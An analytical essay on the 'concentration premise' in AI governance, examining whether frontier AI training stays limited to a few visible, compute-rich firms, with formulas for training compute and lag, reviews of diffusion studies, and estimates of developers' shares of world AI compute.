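# How well the premise of a few visible frontier AI firms has held up

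## The premise and the strategies built on it

AI developers train a modern model by running an enormous quantity of text, code or images through a neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers, and changing those numbers a little at a time until the network predicts the material well. This takes specialised chips, and the most capable models require tens of thousands of them for months. Since the late 2010s, much of the research on governing advanced AI, and some of the law, has been based on the assumption that only a small number of identifiable firms with very large computing budgets could afford to train such models. This assumption is the concentration premise. It appeals to governments because they can meet with a dozen firms and send inspectors to them.

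Frontier developers are the firms whose best models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A developer that reaches a given level after them is a follower.

### Measuring a training run

The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into setting them. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s, which looks nearly the same, is a speed.) For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

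training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network multiplies by the parameter and adds the result, which is two operations. The backward pass, which works out how the parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding four more. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) uses the same factors in its appendix, counting two operations per multiply-add and multiplying by three to cover the forward and backward passes. The rule is approximate, and for models that use only some of their parameters on any one token, only those active parameters count.

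*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. By the rule, its developer would need about 17 trillion tokens. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) assumes Nvidia H100 chips that run at 30% of their top speed and rent for about $5.60 an hour each. At those rates, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours and costs around $520 million. (The paper itself puts the cost at no less than $100 million, but its inputs give that figure for a run the size of GPT-4's, a fifth as large.) To finish in three months, the developer would need about 43,000 chips, which would draw roughly 55 megawatts, not counting cooling.

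Outsiders can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the days they ran and a guess at how busy they were. OpenAI tried both methods on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current boom, and the two answers differed by less than 10%. Agreement that close is lucky, since OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three.

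Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, perhaps a few dozen for a single copy by Sastry and colleagues' estimate. Control over who uses the model therefore depends heavily on whether the developer releases the weights. With a closed model, outsiders can only send requests to the developer's service or to a licensed host, and the developer can refuse a customer or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run them and modify them, and nobody can recall the copies. One research team needed $200 and a single chip to strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model on which Meta had done a fair amount of safety work.

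### From the lone breakthrough to the large budget

Earlier writing on advanced AI gave considerable attention to a different scenario, in which one small team finds the decisive idea and pulls far ahead of everyone else, perhaps because its system can then improve itself. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), the research agenda that shaped much of early AI governance, still considered this possibility. It listed several routes to sudden progress. For example, someone might discover powerful general algorithms, or a new algorithm might put a large stock of existing computers to use at once. Dafoe cited Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom as proponents of rapid general progress, and Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano among those who doubted that it would happen in one place.

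A government can more easily spot a team building frontier AI if the scarce ingredient is computing power ("compute") rather than an idea. To get compute, the team needs money, chips, a building and a power line, all of which leave traces. If the scarce ingredient is an idea, the government has nobody in particular to watch.

The concentration premise is really five claims, and they can fail separately:

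1. Reaching the frontier of capability takes vast amounts of compute.
2. Few organisations can pay for it.
3. Their lead lasts long enough to matter.
4. Outsiders can see who they are and what they are doing.
5. Governments can control the chips they need.

None of the authors who built on the premise held all five without reservation, and some held only one or two.

### Vast compute, and few who can pay

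OpenAI supplied the best-known early evidence for the claim about compute. Its analysts estimated that the number of operations used in the largest published training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, rising more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of improvement in chips, would have produced a sevenfold increase. Sastry and colleagues used a longer record from the research group Epoch and estimated slower growth, with a doubling time of about six months between 2010 and 2023.

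Doubling every six months is still a fourfold rise each year. Over the same period, the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth had to come from spending, and the budget for the largest runs must have roughly tripled each year. Growth in compute therefore limits who can afford the largest runs, but in 2018 this limit was mostly a forecast. OpenAI thought the largest runs of the day used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, which plenty of companies could have afforded.

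Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. Companies outside the technology industry had one strong advantage, their data. A maker of farm machinery, for example, has records that Google lacks of how its machines behave in a field. But researchers were learning to replace data with computation, by training systems in simulated worlds or having them play against themselves. Hwang expected these methods to favour the handful of technology companies that already owned the computers, and expected other industries to end up renting AI from them.

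Two papers from 2024 differ on how many organisations are at the frontier. Buhl and colleagues wrote of "a handful of private companies", adding that non-profit or governmental organisations could in theory join them, while Sastry and colleagues counted "only tens of organizations". The difference matters because a regulator would organise its work quite differently for five firms than for fifty.

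### A lead that lasts

Dafoe's "international AI oligopoly" is the easiest phrase in this literature to over-read. Dafoe observed that AI businesses seemed to enjoy large returns to scale and to cluster in places like Silicon Valley, and reasoned that, if this continued, a few firms could capture most of the value from AI services. The claim is conditional, and it concerns who earns the money. A firm might take most of an industry's revenue while twenty others can build something nearly as good, and the oligopoly would then be of little help to anyone trying to contain a dangerous capability.

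Dafoe mainly asked questions about technical leads, such as whether a leading team could stay ahead by closing off its research, how sure it could be of its rivals' progress, and how easy it is to enter the field or leapfrog the leaders. His closest thing to a recommendation was that, if a race is likely and a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one, it would arguably be better for the leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading. At the time they were doing nearly the opposite, since researchers published most basic work openly.

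Five years later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) based a legislative proposal on the premise. Written by a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, it proposed safety standards for the most capable general-purpose models, duties to register and report, and possibly licences. It described its target as a resource-intensive subset of AI work. Yet one of its three reasons for regulating was that models may proliferate rapidly, through release, theft or imitation, and so escape the first developer's safeguards. The leaders' advantage need not be permanent for the argument to hold, but it must last long enough for somebody to test a model and act on the result before equivalents are widespread. The argument therefore depends on the lag, the time between the leaders first reaching a level of capability and a follower or an open-weight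 model reaching it.

Sastry and colleagues tried to explain how the frontier can stay concentrated while capabilities steadily spread. Better methods and cheaper chips reduce the cost of any fixed level of capability each year, while the cost of the newest level rises. The best models can then stay with a few firms even as last year's capabilities reach everyone. Whether that is good enough depends on the danger. A danger that comes from having a better system than everyone else stays with those few firms. But if the danger comes from any system that crosses a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, the leaders' advantage only delays its spread.

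### Visible firms, controllable chips

Hwang argued for hardware as a point of control earlier than most, calling it "more centralized, more able to be monitored" than software or data. Sastry and colleagues developed the idea in detail and identified four properties that make compute governable.

Compute is *detectable*, because a large training run needs an industrial building, a great deal of power and usually a permit. Detecting a data centre doesn't establish that it is training AI, since a satellite photograph can't show what the machines are computing and most data centres do a lot of work unrelated to AI. Compute is also *excludable*, because a chip in one firm's hands is unavailable to another, and whoever holds it can cut a user off. Algorithms are much harder to restrict, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Finally, compute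 is *quantifiable*, since anyone with access can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for research talent.

The fourth property is a *concentrated supply chain*. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. In 2020 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, had about 90% of the contract market for chips at or below the 10-nanometre class. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The supply of chips was therefore much more concentrated than the developers buying them, so the claim that governments can control chips could remain true even if the number of developers grew.

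### What the authors doubted

Early publications described most of the ways the premise could fail. OpenAI noted that important breakthroughs still came from modest amounts of compute. Hwang warned that the leverage hardware offers "may not be permanent", because worry about access to chips would itself push people to find methods that need fewer of them. That reasoning has held up well. Anderljung and colleagues called a compute cut-off only "an initial way" to identify the relevant models, because good data and new algorithms can also produce leading performance. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulatory use.

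Sastry and colleagues give the longest list of doubts. The first is algorithmic progress, which lets developers get more out of the same chips. The relevant measure is therefore effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and a rule written in raw FLOP will miss gains from better methods. Specialised models may also need far less compute than chatbots. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took, and a model of similar size that designed pathogens would fall below any limit meant for chatbots. Training spread over many small sites would be harder to spot. Countries cut off from chips could smuggle them, rent them abroad or build an industry of their own. Sastry and colleagues thought it unclear how long the underlying trends would continue, and advised regulators to review their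 thresholds at least once a year.

### Four strategies

Governments and researchers drew four main strategies from the premise. One was the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting to the US government, and another of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. No publicly known model had passed the higher threshold at the time. A threshold works only if dangerous capability requires that much compute and someone other than the developer can find out about the training run. It is also easier to defend politically while few developers can afford to train at that scale, because start-ups and universities then fall well below it.

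Chip controls act at an earlier stage. From October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations and restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, but did not restrict gaming chips. These controls depend on the claims about compute and chips being true, but they do not require a long lead, because they are partly meant to lengthen it.

Agreements with or among the leading labs depend on a stronger version of the premise. The leading firms must be few enough to bargain with, and far enough ahead that nobody outside the agreement overtakes them while they hold back. Dafoe sketched a range of international bodies, from an agency that sets safety standards to one that holds a monopoly on the dangerous technology, but judged AI a poor candidate for cooperation in several respects: the parties may not agree on what compliance means, cannot easily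 verify it, and may gain by defecting.

Sastry and colleagues closed by proposing to use the leaders' head start. They expected risky capabilities to come within reach of hardware that no one governs, and wanted society to use its governable compute to build defences before then. A short head start would harm this plan, and any agreement among labs, much more than it would harm thresholds or chip controls.

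| Strategy | Intended effect | Claims it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Apply duties to the riskiest models and spare the rest | The frontier takes vast compute; outsiders can see the work; few can pay (to keep the burden narrow) |
| Chip controls | Slow rivals and limit who can train large models | The frontier takes vast compute; governments can control the chips |
| Agreements with leading labs | Common safety standards, inspection, restraint | Few can pay; their lead lasts; outsiders can see the work |
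| Use of the leaders' head start | Build defences before dangerous capabilities spread | The frontier takes vast compute; the lead lasts |

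## Why large budgets lead and why capabilities spread anyway

Sastry and colleagues argued that the frontier can stay concentrated even as capabilities spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown had already built a simple model of this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023).

The cost of training AI to a given level of performance has fallen while the largest training budgets have risen, two trends that seem to conflict. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020, and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4.

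### One improvement, two effects

A developer invests i dollars in training compute. The price performance of hardware, f_h, determines how many operations those dollars buy. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines how good a model those operations produce. With b for the budget in operations and p for performance:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Each year, a dollar buys more computing operations, and reaching a given level of performance takes fewer of them. In image recognition, the number of operations needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

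Performance here means a number that developers can measure directly, such as a model's error on a test set. Capabilities are what the model can do in the world, such as writing working code. They may appear abruptly while performance improves smoothly.

Progress lowers the cost of reaching any given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. Progress also increases the performance that any given budget buys, which they call the *performance effect*.

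They illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By that time the large investor has moved well beyond X. It can stay ahead without cleverer researchers as long as it has more money and performance keeps improving with more compute.

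The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better efficiency, and that nobody uses a model somebody else trained. Pilz and colleagues then drop each assumption. The leaders' budgets have grown much faster than everyone else's, which widens the gap. Large firms also discover many of the new methods and increasingly keep them private. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon also design some of their own chips, and probably get them more cheaply and earlier than their customers do.

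Released weights reduce the leaders' advantage. When Meta published the weights of Llama 2, people who could never have paid to train the model got it anyway. Someone who steals a model's weights also avoids the cost of training it.

Leaders can also run into a ceiling on performance. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field gains almost nothing from better methods while everyone else catches up. Sometimes the ceiling is practical, as when a voice-controlled device already recognises its fixed list of commands reliably and a better speech model would add little. In competitive uses such as trading, however, a tiny advantage can still be worth a great deal.

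Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first and that others will follow. Overseeing the largest investors therefore addresses the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

### How an advantage becomes a lag

Pilz and colleagues put no years on their time axis. A short formula can add them under stronger assumptions, but its results are illustrative rather than measured.

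Let R be the leader's advantage, meaning the effective compute of its best training run divided by that of the follower's best run. Let G be the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. The follower is now where the leader was when the leader had 1/R of its present effective compute. Therefore:

lag = ln(R) / ln(G)

Suppose training compute grows 4× a year, in line with its doubling every six months between 2010 and 2023, and efficiency grows 3× a year, a round figure for language models. Then G is 4 × 3 = 12. A 100-fold advantage gives a lag of ln 100 / ln 12, or about 1.9 years, and a tenfold advantage gives about 11 months. A four-month lag implies an advantage of only about 2.3-fold, the cube root of 12.

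Faster progress shortens the lag for any fixed advantage. If G were 30, the 100-fold advantage would be worth only 1.4 years.

The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that R and G stay constant, and that the follower trains its own model and releases it as promptly as the leader does. R stays constant only if the follower's effective compute also grows 12-fold a year. With a flat budget, the follower's effective compute grows only through better methods and cheaper chips, perhaps 4.2-fold a year. If it started 100-fold behind, it would need 3.2 years to reach the leader's present level.

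If a follower has a hundredth of the leader's training compute but is only four months behind, something other than its own compute must explain why the gap is so small. The follower may have more efficient methods, or may be using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### The argument that the lead shrinks

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson accept much of this account but expect the leaders' advantage to fade. They imagine two developers. One spends $1,000 on every model it trains, while the other starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. For both, better hardware provides 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective.

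Their measure of performance is *loss*. For each token in a text, a language model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better prediction. Researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to the results of many training runs, and Gundlach and colleagues use one in which loss L depends on training compute C:

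L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the 1.7, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest to about 70% of its previous size, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and removes less.

If both developers start with C₀ operations, the gap between them after t years is:

gap = A × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

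Here A is 1070 and α is 0.155. The poor developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8), and the rich developer's grows about 14-fold (3.57 × 3.92). By the paper's figures, $1,000 initially buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. The gap rises from zero to about 0.20, then falls to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the rich developer is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much as the poor one.

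Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak, with g_h, g_alg and g_i for the yearly growth in hardware, methods and investment:

t = ln[ln(g_h × g_alg × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_alg)] / (α × ln g_i)

With these growth rates, t is 3.3 years. The starting budget does not appear in the formula, so it affects only the calendar date from which t is counted. The exponent matters far more. An older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057 moves the peak to roughly ten years.

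Gundlach and colleagues expect people who only want to run a model to converge faster. They assume that running costs fall ninefold a year. A tenfold fall lets a user run a model ten times larger for the same money. Such a model normally takes about 100 times the training compute, because developers increase the training data along with the size. On these assumptions, users can soon afford to run the best model available. But someone must still train that model and then sell access or release the weights, so the result has no bearing on how many firms can build one.

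Their data follow the same division. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come close to the best models at any price. To compare training budgets, they had to use parameter counts as a rough substitute for compute. In that comparison the gap looked constant or widening, but they called the data inconclusive.

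They describe a "governance window" for regulation, during which a few large organisations are far ahead. Governments can then aim rules at those organisations, and trusted developers can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. Heavier investment by a safety-minded developer might help by lengthening the window, but it would also give a small group more time to accumulate power. Once the window closes, export controls and compute thresholds may not keep frontier capabilities from spreading. Governments would need far more monitoring capacity or have to regulate something else, such as data, algorithms or new research results.

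### What a small gap is worth

The two models differ less than their conclusions do. Pilz and colleagues never specified the shape of f_a, but they noted that rapidly diminishing returns would act much like a ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues essentially specify that shape.

They also measure the lead in loss, but a government preparing for a dangerous capability needs to know it in years. At their growth rates, the lag formula puts the poor developer 2.4 years behind the rich one after five years and 4.8 years behind after ten, even though the gap in loss has by then more than halved from its peak. The lag keeps growing for as long as the rich developer's spending does.

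The disagreement is about whether the last small reductions in loss bring important new capabilities. Pilz and colleagues expect new capabilities to keep appearing as performance improves, and to appear first among the leaders. Gundlach and colleagues think most capabilities level off. They fit an S-shaped curve to exam scores, so better prediction eventually adds little to the score. But no model in their data scored above 80%, so the fitted curve levels off there. They also find that the leaders' advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row.

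They also calculate how much text an ideal judge, who can see the probabilities each model assigns, would need to tell which model predicts better with a 5% chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak of the gap and 30 after ten years. The models become harder to tell apart, but the judge still needs only a sentence or two of text.

OpenAI's figures suggest that small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for loss as the common measure of progress across companies. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal test text, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76, only 0.15 below GPT-4, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses were measured on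 different text from the 0.20 and 0.09 above, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

Progress also hasn't slowed as smoothly as the equations imply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. With a fixed scaling law and steady growth in effective compute, the yearly improvement should have shrunk.

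Loss also misses part of what makes a model capable. Developers first train a model to predict text (*pretraining*) and then reward it for good answers (*reinforcement learning*). Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article, gives examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

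Gundlach and colleagues anticipated this objection and said they were unsure whether their model applied to reinforcement learning or to training on data that AI systems produce themselves. Models could therefore converge in loss while some keep a lasting lead in capability.

### Evidence from 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected far more data. (Thompson also co-wrote "Meek Models".) They gathered exam scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated this regression:

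ln[y / (1 − y)] = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The score y is the share of MMLU-Pro questions a model gets right, adjusted for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of y, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%. The period effect captures methods that everyone adopts, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than others, its "secret sauce". The residual is what remains, which is specific to the individual model.

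They estimate β_c at 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. A model that scored 50% would score about 69%. They convert any other effect into an equivalent compute multiplier by dividing it by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result. The period effect of 0.69 converts to a factor of 7.5, which means a developer in early 2023 needed 7.5 times as much compute for a given score as one in late 2024. The compute needed therefore fell roughly threefold a year, close to the figure in the lag example.

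Compute explains only about a third of the variation across all 809 models. At the frontier it matters much more, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance there to it. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between their best early model, Llama 2 70B, and their best late one, GPT-4.5, which dwarfs the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods. They also compared the smallest models from major developers that could reach a score of 15%. The contributions to each change, in log-odds, were:

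| | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 | Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 30.2% to 73.2% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | +2.9 | +1.5 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model | −1.3 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The frontier result fits Pilz and colleagues' account, in which leaders get ahead by using more compute, but its size is uncertain. The figure for GPT-4.5's training compute, 10^27.6 FLOP, is an outside estimate. If it is too high, the regression overstates the contribution of scale and makes the model look inefficient for its size, and GPT-4.5 does look inefficient. The 5,000-fold increase in compute is also measured from a low starting point, Llama 2. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier with about 25 times as much training compute, so the increase describes the sample better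 than the industry.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the estimated closed models, ending with the open-weight DeepSeek V3 instead. Compute again contributed the most. But this comparison has its own problems, because the contributions add up to 1.2, while the scores imply a rise of about 1.8 and the paper reports 2.5.

The compute figure for DeepSeek V3 is doubtful too. The paper's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches a calculation using all 671 billion of the model's parameters, but the model uses only about 37 billion on any one token. Counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only four times Llama 2's total. With the regression's coefficients unchanged, scale would then contribute about 0.5 and shared methods 0.7. Scale may well still be the main driver at the frontier, but this check doesn't establish that.

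The evidence for the access effect is stronger. The compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small ones. Some of that reduction depends on compute that other people paid for. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it on that model's outputs. The compute figure covers only the retraining.

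Efficiency also varied widely, contrary to the assumption in both theoretical models. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A developer with ten or twenty times as many chips therefore doesn't reliably have the better model.

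The evidence on diminishing returns is mixed. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 to the log-odds among the larger half of major developers' models, compared with 1.10 among the smaller half. This result supports Gundlach and colleagues, though errors in the estimated compute of closed models would also flatten the relationship. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change over time in the effect of extra compute.

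MMLU-Pro is only one exam, and its scores cannot rise above 100%. Repeating the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, gave similar results. Compute accounted for about three-quarters of frontier performance there, and shared methods improved efficiency 11-fold.

### Progress after the data end

The sample stops in March 2025 and excludes *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, because Mertens and colleagues had no figures for the compute such models use while answering. With ten of them added, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. The omission matters because reasoning models arrived just as progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast.

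Anthropic's recent models suggest that better methods now account for much of the improvement. In December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. McCandlish also said that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The compute figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Because McCandlish said only "most" models, the largest may have used more.

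If better methods keep the leaders ahead, followers can catch up only as fast as they learn or rediscover those methods, and publishing them may not be enough to close the gap. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses new methods that help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and become more valuable as runs grow. Its example is mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parameters on each token. In Davidson's illustrative numbers, which are made up, the design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues assume that their $1,000 developer gets the full 2.8-fold improvement every year. If many methods work like mixture of experts, that developer would gain less each year and fall further behind than their equations predict.

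## How many firms are at the frontier

Buhl and colleagues refer to a handful of frontier companies, and Sastry and colleagues to tens of organisations. Both could be right, because they may have been counting different things. The total ranges from two or three to nearly fifty, depending on whether one counts the firms with the most chips, the models above a given amount of training compute, the developers selling language models, or the firms whose models score best.

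### Computing power

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half between them. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave each of the five developers' compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed as the developer's chips of all kinds. The last column below divides those figures by 16 million, the May estimate of the world total.

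| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

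Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing power from the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, which OpenAI disclosed was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and surrounding equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts would run 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times as many operations, so the same power would run the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mixture of chips follows Nvidia's sales, with a delay of up to two quarters for installation, and estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by plausible rental prices and got 1.64 million.

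The other estimates rest on weaker evidence. Anthropic's depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have used cheaper chips or increased its spending late in the year, or OpenAI may have guessed wrong. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips but also use them to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and Google rents many to customers. Estimates of how much their AI laboratories get are partly guesswork, so OpenAI's narrow lead over Google DeepMind may not be real.

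The world total is uncertain too. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The figure of 16 million assumes that each chip takes three months to install, which gives the five developers about 38% of working compute. If installation takes six months, the total falls to 12 million and their share rises to 51%. The five developers therefore probably had less than half of working compute.

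That still leaves perhaps ten million H100-equivalents outside the five laboratories. At 43,000 H100s for each three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP, they could in principle support more than 200 such runs at once. In practice, they are spread over recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology, smaller language-model developers and running open-weight models. A newcomer's difficulty is paying for enough of this compute to train a large model.

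### The leaders' rising share

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch AI illustrates what happens if this continues with a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the supply of chips. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

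Newer figures point the same way. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. New computing capacity worldwide has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count. But spending grows faster than compute when prices rise, and hourly chip prices had risen about 30% by May.

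The leaders rent most of this hardware, often from one another. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. Colossus 1 was about half of xAI's compute at the end of 2025, so this one contract changed the table considerably. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) value Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The table could change back, because either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for the first agreement.

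Google supplies Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and rents capacity from SpaceX. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud alone, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

The five largest owners of AI chips, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google had roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Only Google and Meta are also among the five largest users. Ownership is more concentrated than use, and a government could learn a good deal about frontier developers from the companies that rent them chips.

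### Models above a threshold

Counting the models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute gives a much larger and faster-growing number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reported that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025, and two had passed 10²⁶. The table shows the paper's median forecasts to 2028, each followed by its 90% range.

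| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by year-end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by year-end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

They started with the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In those years, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of each year's largest.

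The contrast between the rising counts and the flat one is the most useful result in the paper, but the flatness follows almost entirely from an assumption. Let s be the share of a year's training compute that the largest single run takes. If developers' choices of model size are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, then:

models within a factor of ten of the largest ≈ ln(10) / s

Kumar and Manning draw s from the same distribution every year, mostly between 5% and 50% and centred on about 16%. At 16% the formula gives about 14 models, close to their medians. At 50% it gives about five, and at 5% about 46. Because the distribution never changes, the forecast assumes that the number of models near the top stays steady, so it can't be used to test whether the top will stay sparsely populated. Past counts offer some support for the assumption. The number of models within a factor of ten of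 the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, with no upward trend even though the largest runs grew enormously.

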